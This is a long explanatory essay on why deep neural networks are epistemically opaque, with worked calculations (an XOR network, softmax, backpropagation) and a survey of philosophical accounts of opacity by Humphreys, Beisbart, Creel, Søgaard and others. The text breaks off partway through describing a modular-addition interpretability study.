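# Why deep neural networks are hard to understand, and whether science can accept it

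## What happens inside a deep network when it classifies something?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates in layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers. People use these networks mainly to classify. A classifier takes an input, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels, and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "wolf". Deep networks do this well enough that scientists in many fields now rely on them. They also have a reputation as black boxes, because people who can print out every number in a network often cannot say why it put a particular input into a particular class. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity. Roughly, a process is opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that matters for knowing its result. No single step of the computation is hard to follow, so the explanation below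 starts with the arithmetic.

### Units and layers

The basic part of a network is the unit, which engineers also call a neuron, although modern networks owe little to biology. A unit receives some numbers x1, x2, ..., xn. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias:

z = w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wnxn + b

It then applies a simple function to z and passes on the result. Perhaps the most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, z is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive.

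The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Two networks of the same design differ only in these numbers.

In the simplest arrangement, every unit in the first layer receives the whole input, every unit in the second layer receives all the outputs of the first, and nothing flows backwards. Engineers call the layers between input and output "hidden", meaning only that their outputs are intermediate results, which anyone who runs the program can print.

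Extra layers would add nothing to what a network can compute without the ReLU or some other function whose graph is not a straight line. Suppose the first layer computed only W1x + b1, where W1 is the table of its weights, and the second multiplied the result by W2 and added b2. The result would be W2W1x + (W2b1 + b2), which is again a set of weighted sums with biases. A hundred such layers could be replaced by one in the same way, but the ReLU's bend at zero prevents this.

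### A network worked by hand

The "exclusive or" function takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit with a yes-or-no output cannot compute it. Such a unit outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive or, it must output 0 for (0, 0), so b cannot be positive. It must output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w1 + b and w2 + b are both above zero, and so is their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b. Since b is zero or negative, subtracting one b cannot make that sum smaller. So w1 + w2 + b is also above zero, and the unit outputs 1 for (1, 1), where it should output 0.

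Two layers are enough. Let the hidden layer have two units and the output layer one:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)

y = h1 - 2 × h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0, -1) = 0 | 0 - 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 - 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 - 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(0, 2) = 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 2 - 2 = 0 |

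This network has nine parameters. The hidden layer has four weights and two biases, and the output has two weights and a bias of zero. Jurafsky and Martin, who adapt the network from an earlier textbook, also apply a ReLU to the output, which doesn't change any of the four results.

A person can understand this network as well as check its arithmetic. The value h1 is the number of inputs that are 1, and h2 is 1 only when both are. So the output is the number of inputs that are 1, minus 2 if both are. Someone who understands this can explain why (1, 1) gives 0. They can also predict that changing the -2 to -1 would make (1, 1) give 1, so the network would compute "at least one" instead of "exactly one". And they can see that (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden values, so the output cannot depend on which input was 1.

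### Scores, classes and training

A network that chooses among many classes has one output unit for each, and that unit's output is the class's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the six scores 0.6, 1.1, -1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and -1.1 become about 0.055, 0.090, 0.007, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010. The program reports the class with the largest number, here the fifth. Softmax keeps the scores in order, so the fifth class would have come first without it. Networks use softmax because training requires numbers that can serve as probabilities.

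A person picked the nine parameters in the network above, but nobody picks them in a real network. Engineers choose the design, including the number of layers and the number of units in each, and set the initial weights to small random numbers. They also need a large set of correctly labeled examples, and for each one they compute a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. In the example above, the loss is -ln(0.74), or about 0.30, if the fifth class was correct, and -ln(0.010), or about 4.6, if the sixth was.

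Training consists of lowering this loss in small steps. For every parameter the computer works out the slope, that is, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly while the others stayed put. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = old w - (learning rate) × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

This is gradient descent. The slopes come from an algorithm called backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back through the layers, multiplying local slopes. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the function L = c(a + 2b), at a = 3, b = 1 and c = -2. The bracket is 5, so L is -10. L falls by 2 for each unit increase in the bracket, and the bracket rises by 2 for each unit increase in b, so the slope for b is -2 × 2 = -4. Raising b from 1 to 1.01 takes L from -10 to -10.04, which matches this slope. A deep network has a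 longer chain of multiplications, but each step works the same way.

The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, not on how it arrived at that probability. If every wolf in the training pictures stands on snow, parameters that respond to snow can lower the loss as effectively as parameters that respond to the shape of a muzzle.

### A real image classifier

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of networks called ResNets. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, is still a convenient example. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers.

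The first layer slides 64 small sets of weights across the image. Each set covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, so it has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, and the computer applies it at 112 × 112 positions. This layer has 9,408 weights but needs about 118 million multiplications. Later layers process the results in a similar way. Between them, the network performs a few other simple operations: rescaling numbers, taking the largest of several neighbours, averaging, and adding a block's input to its output (the "residual" trick that gives the family its name). The last layer computes 1,000 scores as weighted sums of 2,048 numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

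The documentation for *resnet50* in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, lists 25,557,032 parameters and 4.09 billion operations per image for its version of the network. Kaiming He and colleagues give 3.8 billion for the original, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Each operation is no harder than those in the table above, but a person doing one a second without sleep would need about 130 years to process a single photograph.

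Training also involves large numbers. Kaiming He and colleagues used 1.28 million images, in batches of 256, for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the whole collection. Every step could adjust every parameter. The result depends on the details of the procedure. PyTorch offers two sets of parameters for the same ResNet-50 design, produced by two training recipes. With one set, the network's first choice is correct for 76.1% of ImageNet test images, and with the other, 80.9%. Each set is a list of 25,557,032 numbers, and someone who read through both lists could hardly tell which was which.

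ResNet-50 is small by recent standards. The largest model in *DINOv3* (2025) has 6.7 billion parameters and needs 3,550 billion operations for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. That figure seems to count multiplications and additions separately, so the model does a few hundred times the work of ResNet-50, rather than nearly nine hundred times. It can also serve as a classifier, because it came with a ready-made layer for sorting images into the ImageNet classes, as *CanViT* (2026) notes. In places, it multiplies numbers computed from the image by one another, where ResNet-50 would use fixed weights, but it still relies on sums, products and a few simple functions.

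### Open to inspection, and still not understood

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", and someone asks why. An investigator with the parameters can give a true and complete account of the calculation. The "wolf" score was the highest because certain numbers in the layer below, multiplied by certain weights, added up to more than the sums for the other classes. Those numbers came from the layer below that, and so on down to the pixels. But the person wanted to know which features of the picture mattered, and whether the label would have been the same against another background. A person can read such answers off the formulas for the nine-parameter network. The formulas for ResNet-50 are equally available, but its 25 million parameters are unnamed, and finding out what the individual units respond to takes research.

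The husky example comes from an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), for which researchers deliberately built a bad classifier. They took the outputs of an early layer of an existing image network and trained a simple classifier on them, using 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its classifications to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight of the ten were correct. The two errors were a husky on snow, labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, labelled a husky. Only 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and 10 said they trusted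 it to work in the real world.

The students saw only pictures and labels, so the experiment does not test how much inspecting the classifier's parameters would have helped them. It does show that a classifier can be right most of the time for a bad reason without trained people noticing. The researchers knew about the snow because they had built it into the experiment.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) analyzes a model that distinguishes Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes. The analysis suggested that the model relied partly on grass and the tops of human heads. To check, the researchers pasted a person into the corner of sixty pictures. The average score for "Siberian husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the score for "Alaskan malamute", whereas a blank patch in place of the person lowered it only to 0.342. The model's score therefore depended partly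 on the person, who has no bearing on the dog's breed. No single parameter records this dependence, which the researchers found by using a special method and then altering the pictures.

Secrecy is a different problem. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and refuses to publish the parameters, outsiders cannot inspect the computation. Disclosure would sometimes be enough to make a model understandable. A lender's secret formula, for example, might have only five terms, which any customer could follow. ResNet-50 is hard to understand even though it is fully public. Anyone can download its parameters as a 97.8-megabyte file, and PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* gives the dozen or so lines of code that load them, run a photograph through the network and name the class. Publishing a company's secret deep network would likewise let outsiders inspect it, but they would still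 find it hard to understand.

Technical training does not remove the difficulty either. A short course can teach someone what weights and softmax are, and that is enough to follow the computation. A reader who has checked the four rows of the table above already knows most of the kinds of step in ResNet-50, but still could not say why it called a particular husky a wolf. The engineers who design such networks know far more, but they chose the layers and the learning rate, while training produced the 25 million values.

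## What does it mean to call a network epistemically opaque?

Suppose a clinic uses a network to classify photographs of moles as benign or malignant, and it gives one patient's mole a 0.9 probability of being malignant. The patient, the dermatologist and the engineer who trained the network might all say they don't know why, but for different reasons. The patient may never have seen the program, the dermatologist may be unable to read it, and the engineer may be able to read it but not know what in the photograph mattered. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of epistemic opacity, which differ on what a person must lack for a network to be opaque to them and what would supply it.

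### Opaque to whom, and when?

The term comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations such as climate models. His 2009 definition is the one that others cite most, according to Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. It has a weaker and a stronger form:

- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if, at t, X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements.
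- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

In a 2004 book, Humphreys described the opposite condition, transparency. A process is transparent to people who can break it down, from input to output, into steps that are acceptable, individually and together, by the standards of their field. The nine-parameter network that computes exclusive or (XOR) is transparent in this sense, because a person can say what each of its three units contributes.

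Under the 2009 definition, opacity is a property of processes, not objects. An equation or an algorithm is therefore never opaque in itself, as San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, although the process of running it may be. In the clinic's case, the computation that leads from the photograph to 0.9 is opaque, but the file of 25 million parameters, strictly speaking, is not.

Opacity also depends on the person and the time. A child who cannot yet multiply finds the nine-parameter network opaque, but may not a few years later. San Pedro describes ordinary opacity as depending on what a person knows, so it can be removed by learning everything relevant. Essential opacity depends only on the person's capacities, so study does not remove it. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) suggests that when people call a network opaque without saying to whom, they presumably mean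 opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability.

Humphreys thought that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because nobody can examine and justify every element of such fast and complex computations. The same reasoning applies to the mole's score, since nobody could live long enough to work through the 4 billion operations behind it. Greif takes "essentially" to mean only that an agent has no realistic way around its limits, and notes that Humphreys considered forms of science that AI systems could follow and people could not.

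Humphreys also suggested in 2004 that such a process would become transparent, in principle, if someone slowed it down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel disagrees in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Speed doesn't prevent understanding, since modern computers run even the simplest calculations too fast to watch, and people understand them afterwards from the code and logs. Size is a real obstacle, because checking every step could take longer than a human lifetime. But Creel's more important point is that someone who checked every step might still not know how the steps work together, or how much each contributed to the result.

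### Checking every step without understanding the result

Beisbart turns this point into an objection to the definition, starting with the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". If the elements of the mole classification are the network's 50 layers, the engineer knows them all and the classification is not opaque. If they are the 4 billion operations, nobody knows them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, because no one who wonders about the mole wants to know the result of the three-millionth multiplication.

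Durán and Formanek proposed a fix in 2018. As Beisbart summarises it, they call a computation opaque when people cannot check its correctness by hand. This avoids the difficulty because a person cannot check the whole computation, however it is divided up. Beisbart finds the definition too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. Susan knows that a variable v was above 1 at some step, and that at the step before, v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. She may not realise that the second fact is the reason for the first. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one of the steps had gone differently.

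If Susan had checked the mole calculation, she would be certain that the network's formulas give 0.9 for this photograph. She might still have no idea whether the score would have been 0.2 without the ruler the nurse laid beside the mole.

Susan lacks understanding, which Beisbart explains using an account by the philosopher Alison Hills. On this account, a person who understands why something happened can follow an explanation of it and give one. They can also reason about similar cases, inferring how the result would change if the conditions did and which conditions would have produced a different result. Beisbart then defines an application of a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists, who have set it up and just run it for the first time, find it hard to know and understand why the outcome arose, and a method as being as opaque as its typical applications.

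Beisbart gives two answers to the objection that scientists can answer "what if" questions by changing something and running the program again. The first is that this takes too much computing time. One month of simulated climate in a low-resolution version of the British model HadCM3 takes about four hours of processor time. This answer does not apply in the clinic, where the engineer can quickly edit the photograph and rerun the network a thousand times. The second answer, which is more convincing, is that repeated runs mostly teach people rough, qualitative rules. A thousand edits of one photograph show how the score for that mole responds to those edits, but not how the network treats the next patient's mole.

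In another respect, the clinic's network is harder to understand than a climate model. One such model, HadCM3, predicted that sea level would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart argues that scientists can know why it predicted this without following the arithmetic, because they know the starting conditions and the equations for ocean and atmosphere, and have tested whether the program solves those equations. It is much harder to understand the figure well enough to say how a different treatment of clouds would change it. For the network's output on the mole, even the easier kind of knowledge is missing, because nobody wrote down equations about skin. Beisbart leaves open whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation, but by his definition this missing knowledge is a reason to think it is.

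San Pedro also wants degrees of opacity and gets them without replacing Humphreys's definition. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or to the same person at an earlier time, and two processes can differ in how opaque they are to the same person. Scientists can even lower the degree by changing the process. San Pedro's example is a pendulum of length L swinging at an angle θ, which obeys

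d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where g is the strength of gravity. Standard methods do not solve this equation for large swings, so a computer has to approximate the motion in many small steps. For small angles, however, sin θ is nearly equal to θ. (At 10 degrees the two differ by about 0.5%, and at 60 degrees by about 21%.) Putting θ in place of sin θ gives an equation with an exact solution:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

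Here θ₀ is the pendulum's starting angle. Anyone who can read the formula can see that a longer pendulum swings more slowly. San Pedro counts this second process as fully transparent, but admits that the opacity may only have moved into the expert's judgement that the simplification is safe. The example also depends on a theory of pendulums that shows when the simplification works. The clinic has no comparable theory of what its network does with moles, so it cannot tell in advance which simplifications would be safe.

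These accounts all tie opacity to what people know or find difficult. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from the observer's limits nor changes with them, and so needs another explanation. Alvarado calls such cases agent-neutral or agent-independent. A lost record is plausibly such a case. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the pictures in random order. If the engineer saved neither the starting weights nor the order, nobody can work out from the final parameters what path training took, even with perfect memory and endless patience. Humphreys's weaker definition still covers this case, since the observer does not know all the relevant elements. The stronger one fits badly, because it points to the observer's nature when the cause is missing information. So Alvarado's objection is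 stronger against the usual explanation of opacity than against the basic definition. Better record-keeping would have helped in such a case, but better education would not.

### Several kinds of opacity in one diagnosis

Other writers classify opacity by its source or its object. *How the machine "thinks"* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) names three sources. The first is secrecy, since the company that sells the mole classifier may refuse to release it. The second is a lack of technical skill, which would keep the dermatologist from reading the program even if the company released it. The third, which also affects the engineer, is what Burrell describes, in a passage Creel quotes, as a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Training adjusted 25 million numbers to lower the loss, and nothing in that procedure favoured numbers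 that correspond to a dermatologist's terms, such as an irregular border.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of opacity that can remain even when a program isn't secret and its users are skilled. Users may not know which algorithm the program carries out (functional opacity), how the code carries it out (structural opacity), or what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data (run opacity).

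Run opacity arises at the clinic if the network takes each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, but the new camera's software delivers blue first. The algorithm and the code are both correct, but the 0.9 is unreliable. Creel's own example is a balloon-borne telescope whose data are corrupted when cosmic rays flip bits in the computer. For structural opacity, Creel describes CLASS and CAMB, two standard cosmology software packages whose coding errors went unnoticed until scientists compared their results. The clinic's engineer also depends on library code, and may not know how every function in it behaves.

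Functional opacity needs more care because machine learning involves two algorithms. The engineer knows gradient descent, the algorithm that trained the network. The second algorithm is whatever procedure the trained network uses to tell moles apart. Creel argues that people could trace the response of every unit in a smaller network, and in that sense know how the code works, but still lack functional transparency because they don't know how the learned algorithm arrives at its classifications.

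Florian Boge's 2022 distinction between how-opacity and what-opacity is specific to deep networks. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), how-opacity concerns how a network learns, and what-opacity concerns what it learns. Greif defines them slightly differently, as a lack of insight into how a model operates and into what it represents. At the clinic, how-opacity in the first sense concerns the months in which the engineer trained the network, while in Greif's sense it concerns the fraction of a second in which the network processed the photograph. What-opacity is much the same in both. The clinic does not know whether the network has learned to respond to uneven colour, ragged edges, or the rulers that doctors tend to place beside moles they are worried about.

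In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Anders Søgaard (2024) distinguishes inference-opacity from training-opacity to ask which properties of a network cause each. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it after training cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. In the mole example, inference-opacity means not knowing why this photograph gets 0.9, and training-opacity means not knowing why a given weight ended up at, say, 0.013, or which training pictures pushed it there.

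These last two are distinct even in the network for exclusive or. Doubling both weights into the first hidden unit and halving the weight on its output, from 1 to 0.5, changes the parameters but leaves all four results the same. If training had produced one of these versions, a person could explain every output completely without knowing why training had produced that version rather than the other.

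Inference-opacity and what-opacity can separate as well. Researchers might establish that the network responds to uneven colour, ragged edges and rulers. They would then know a good deal about what it has learned. But for a mole with even colour, a ragged edge and a ruler beside it, they could still be unable to say which of these produced the 0.9. The remedies differ accordingly:

| What someone does | What becomes less opaque | What can stay opaque |
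|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the parameters | Whatever secrecy was hiding | What the network has learned, even to experts |
| The dermatologist learns to read the code | The program, to the dermatologist | Everything that is opaque to the engineer |
| A technician checks the camera's files and the hardware | The particular run | The learned algorithm |
| Researchers find out which visible features raise the score | What the network has learned | Why the training data led to these parameters |
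| The engineer keeps the starting weights and the order of the pictures | The course of training | Why this mole scored 0.9 |

Creel concludes that people can aim for the kind of transparency their task requires. The technician looking for the colour fault does not need to know the learned algorithm, but knowing it is more useful to a dermatologist deciding whether to overrule the network.

### Are networks black boxes at all?

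Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the assumption, shared by all of these writers, that something about neural networks is opaque. They argue that people know the structure of the networks because people designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. They therefore consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say that nobody knows how networks work, or to call them black boxes. They compare such claims to mysterianism, the view that humans cannot understand the human mind, and think these claims help to sell AI by mystifying it. They grant that networks behave in ways nobody can predict or control, but argue that the same is true of other computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", which experts nonetheless understand.

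A single unit does almost the same mathematics as logistic regression, a standard statistical model that scientists understand well. Guest and colleagues also ask what changes when there are thousands of units, if people understand one. The computer scientist who blogs as kripken (2026) quotes this passage in a long reply.

Some of the case is sound. Being unable to predict a system is different from failing to understand it, and opacity is not unique to neural networks, since Humphreys introduced the term for simulations. People in these debates also often leave "understanding" undefined. When a computer scientist wrote in 2023 that nobody understands how large AI models work, a commentary in Communications of the ACM asked in response what it would mean to understand them.

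However, the argument covers only the design of the layers, the rule for training and the purpose of the network. It does not address secrecy, a lack of skill, or the gap between the function that engineers want a network to approximate and the one it ends up computing. The wolf-and-husky classifier had such a gap because it depended on snow. The clinic, too, can know that it wanted a function from moles to diagnoses without knowing whether the ruler affects the network's diagnosis.

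Exclusive or is a problem for the argument from the single unit, because a small group of units can compute it but a single yes-or-no unit cannot. What the group computes depends on how its weights combine, so understanding each unit separately is not enough. The comparison with pendulums has a similar weakness. People may be unable to forecast a chaotic pendulum, but they know what every term in its equation stands for, which they don't know for the 25 million parameters.

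Kripken thinks the dispute comes from skipping a level. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system is for, the algorithm it uses, and the physical details of how it runs. Guest and colleagues describe the first and the last, which kripken agrees people understand in networks, but they leave out the algorithm. Kripken gives the example of a conventional chess program. An opponent who learns that it looks only three moves ahead can prepare a threat that takes four. Knowing that the program plays chess does not reveal this weakness, and neither does access to the computer until someone works out how far ahead it searches. Similarly, a dermatologist who learned that the clinic's network relied on rulers could crop them out of the images.

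Guest and colleagues do concede, in the passages that kripken quotes, that people do not understand the data that a network stores in compressed form. This is a large concession because compression needs a method, as kripken replies, and different networks can compress the same data differently. A chess network might, for example, reduce every position to a count of the pieces, weighted by value. Nobody chose this method, whether one calls it stored data or a learned algorithm, and someone has to investigate the trained network to find it.

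*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts how researchers did this for a network trained to add. The sums were modular, meaning they wrap around like hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. One way to get this answer is to turn the hand 270 degrees for the 9 and 150 degrees for the 5. That makes 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network had learned a method of this kind, treating numbers as rotations and combining them with sines and cosines. Its designers knew the task, the layers and the training rule, which is everything that Guest and colleagues list, but they had not anticipated the method. But nothing about it was mysterious once people with the right mathematics had looked.

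Raleigh and Knoks (2025) keep the notion of opacity, which Guest and colleagues want to drop, and try to clarify it in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*. They cite Marr and the distinctions drawn by Burrell, Creel, Boge and Søgaard. They also cite the study of modular addition and several like it, including one on how a small language model judges which of two numbers is greater. In such studies, researchers discovered the mechanisms of networks that people already knew how to build, so knowing how to build a network is not the same as knowing its mechanism.

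Much therefore depends on what "mechanism" means. For Marcin Rabiza, who applies ideas from the philosophy of science to deep learning, explaining a network mechanistically means finding the components that matter to its decisions and working out what each of them does. A complete list of parameters does not meet that standard, so the clinic's network is not yet a known mechanism. But the researchers who look for mechanisms inside networks share no formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges, so the complaint about loose vocabulary applies to them too.

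## Which properties of deep networks make them opaque?

People have blamed the opacity of deep networks on their number of parameters, continuous values, nonlinear functions, lack of assigned meanings for parameters, and training on one batch of examples after another. Søgaard examines these five properties and concludes that a large number of parameters is enough to make a model's outputs hard to explain (inference-opacity), and that training on one batch after another is enough to make its parameters hard to trace back to the data (training-opacity) if the order of the examples matters.

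Knowing which properties make networks opaque would help engineers who want to make them easier to understand. Some networks, for example, use weights that can take only two values. This restriction would help if continuous values caused opacity, but would achieve little if size is the cause.

### Adding one property at a time

To test whether a property makes deep networks opaque, Søgaard starts with a model that people already find transparent, adds the property in the most natural way, and judges whether the result is opaque. He does not remove the property from a deep network and check whether the network becomes transparent, because that test fails if opacity has several causes. He compares this to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, which would still be hard to read with shorter sentences.

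He uses two kinds of transparent model. One is the decision tree, a nested set of if-then questions. His example tree returns 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is the exclusive-or function again, since the tree returns 1 when exactly one of "red" and "box" is true.

The other kind, a Naive Bayes classifier, counts how often each feature occurs in each class and multiplies the proportions. Suppose half of the training shapes belong to class 1, and boxes make up 90% of class 1 and 50% of class 0. For a new box, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the classifier chooses class 1, with a probability of 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. Anyone can follow this calculation and, given the training shapes, recount them to see where the proportions came from.

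| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parameters without assigned meaning | No | No |
| Step-by-step training that depends on order | No | Yes |

To show how size can make a model opaque, Søgaard imagines a Naive Bayes classifier for film reviews. A positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a person can explain the result by saying that the four outweigh the two. In a review of 100,000 words, the same proportions would give 8,000 positive words and 4,000 negative ones, too many for anyone to keep in mind. He concludes that a large enough Naive Bayes classifier is inference-opaque, as is a tree with thousands of nested questions. Neither is training-opaque, because simple counts still explain each number. For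 example, someone can explain the weight of "superb" by counting the training reviews that contain it.

Continuous values don't explain why deep networks are opaque, since Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities and is easy to follow. A small decision tree that uses a person's height and age is just as easy to follow, so the point holds even if probabilities are unusually familiar.

Critics complain that nobody assigned a meaning to a network's hidden units. Søgaard compares such a unit to mass, which physicists calculate as volume times density and then multiply by velocity to get momentum. Adding a question about mass to a small decision tree does not make the tree opaque. Mass is an easy case, though, because people already have a concept of it. A fairer test would add a nameless quantity, such as 0.37 times height minus 2.1 times age. But a small tree could use that too, and the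 formula would still show how height and age affect the result.

### Two thresholds in a row

Small decision trees are nonlinear and easy to follow, so nonlinearity alone is not enough either. The worry is that nonlinear steps become hard to follow in sequence. Søgaard's example has two steps:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and x otherwise

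| Range of x | f(x) | g(x) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or less | x, which is not above 15 | x | 10 gives 10 |
| Above 15, up to 30 | x, which is above 15 | 4x + 3 | 20 gives 83 |
| Above 30 | 3x + 4, which is above 94 | 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19 | 40 gives 499 |

Søgaard uses the term ReLU loosely for these steps, since the result jumps from 15 to just over 63 as x passes 15, and a true ReLU has no jumps. Two steps give three ranges, which a person can easily learn. No one could learn a long sequence of steps, but Søgaard attributes that to its length, and therefore to size.

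True ReLUs can produce many more ranges than this example suggests. Take a layer of two units that computes

t(x) = 2 × max(0, x) - 4 × max(0, x - 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Feeding the result into a second such layer gives four straight pieces, and each further layer doubles the number. Ten layers give 1,024 pieces, and twenty layers, with only 40 units, give more than a million. In a footnote, Søgaard accepts that depth adds complexity, and that one design may need a million parameters to express what another expresses with a thousand. He still attributes the opacity of both designs to size.

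### Fathomable and intelligible models

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, gives linearity a larger role. He calls a model fathomable if a person can take in all of it at once, and intelligible if an expert can inspect it part by part. A linear model with a million weights is intelligible but not fathomable. Zerilli considers deep networks neither, although they are "tractable", meaning that every operation in them is explicit and computable.

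Deep networks are opaque because their inputs interact, so the effect of changing one input depends on the others. In a linear model that scores reviews, removing a word changes the score by that word's weight, whatever other words the review contains. In a nine-parameter network that computes exclusive or, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output if x2 is 0 and lowers it if x2 is 1. With thousands of inputs, people cannot separate these effects.

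Søgaard objects with the example of a small Naive Bayes classifier plus a rule that returns "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The combination is nonlinear, yet a child could follow the added rule. He also notes that programmers can generally translate a deep network into a decision tree. He argues that if networks are never intelligible, trees should not be either, and that only size can separate the trees people can understand from those they can't.

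The small example shows that a model can be intelligible without being linear. Zerilli seems to accept this in practice, because the paper includes long rule lists and random forests, which are nonlinear, among the intelligible systems. The translation into trees is weaker evidence, because the tree can be far larger than the network. A tree that found the right straight piece for the 40-unit network above would need more than a million end points.

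Zerilli's distinction therefore partly holds. Even if a Naive Bayes classifier has a million other weights, a person can say what would happen if the word "superb" were removed from a review. On Beisbart's account, answering such "what if" questions is part of understanding. A huge Naive Bayes classifier is thus less opaque than a deep network with as many parameters, but Søgaard's test doesn't capture this difference because it only sorts models into opaque and transparent.

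### Are the properties harmful together?

Deep networks usually have all five properties at once, and a combination could cause opacity even if most of the properties in it would not do so alone. Søgaard replies that not all networks have all five, since some omit nonlinear functions and others use weights with only two possible values. He adds that some algorithms people usually consider transparent are also large, rely on parameters without assigned meaning and learn step by step. One example is the online random forest, which combines the votes of many trees and updates them as data arrive. He has also found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties.

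The forest does not fit well with his main conclusion. If size is enough for inference-opacity, a large forest is opaque, however people usually describe it. A small forest is transparent, but that shows only that unassigned meaning and step-by-step training do not make a small model opaque. It does not show how size and nonlinearity interact.

A network with 1,000 inputs, 100 hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and one output has about 100 million parameters. Without the ReLUs, its layers would collapse into a single weighted sum with 1,000 weights and one bias. The nonlinearity that ReLUs add doesn't make a small tree hard to understand, but in a large network it prevents the easiest simplification, which is to multiply the layers together.

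### Large but regular systems

The collapsing network suggests that a system might be opaque because it has no short description, rather than because it is large. For example, a decision tree might ask 20 yes-or-no questions and return 1 if the number of yeses is odd. Written out in full, it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, end points, but one sentence describes it completely. Zerilli cites a related idea from David Marr, who wrote in 1977 of phenomena in which many processes act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description".

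Søgaard's argument about size already depends on this idea. He says that a large Naive Bayes classifier is opaque because some problems have no sparse solution, one in which a few features determine the result. But an explanation can be short even when many features matter. If all the words in the 100,000-word review have weights of similar size, a person can explain the result by saying that positive words outnumber negative ones two to one.

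Even when a network has a short description, someone has to find it, as a well-known experiment with modular addition illustrates. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 113. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, and its dimensions imply a little over 226,000 parameters. It classified each pair of numbers into one of 113 classes, the possible remainders from 0 to 112. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest.

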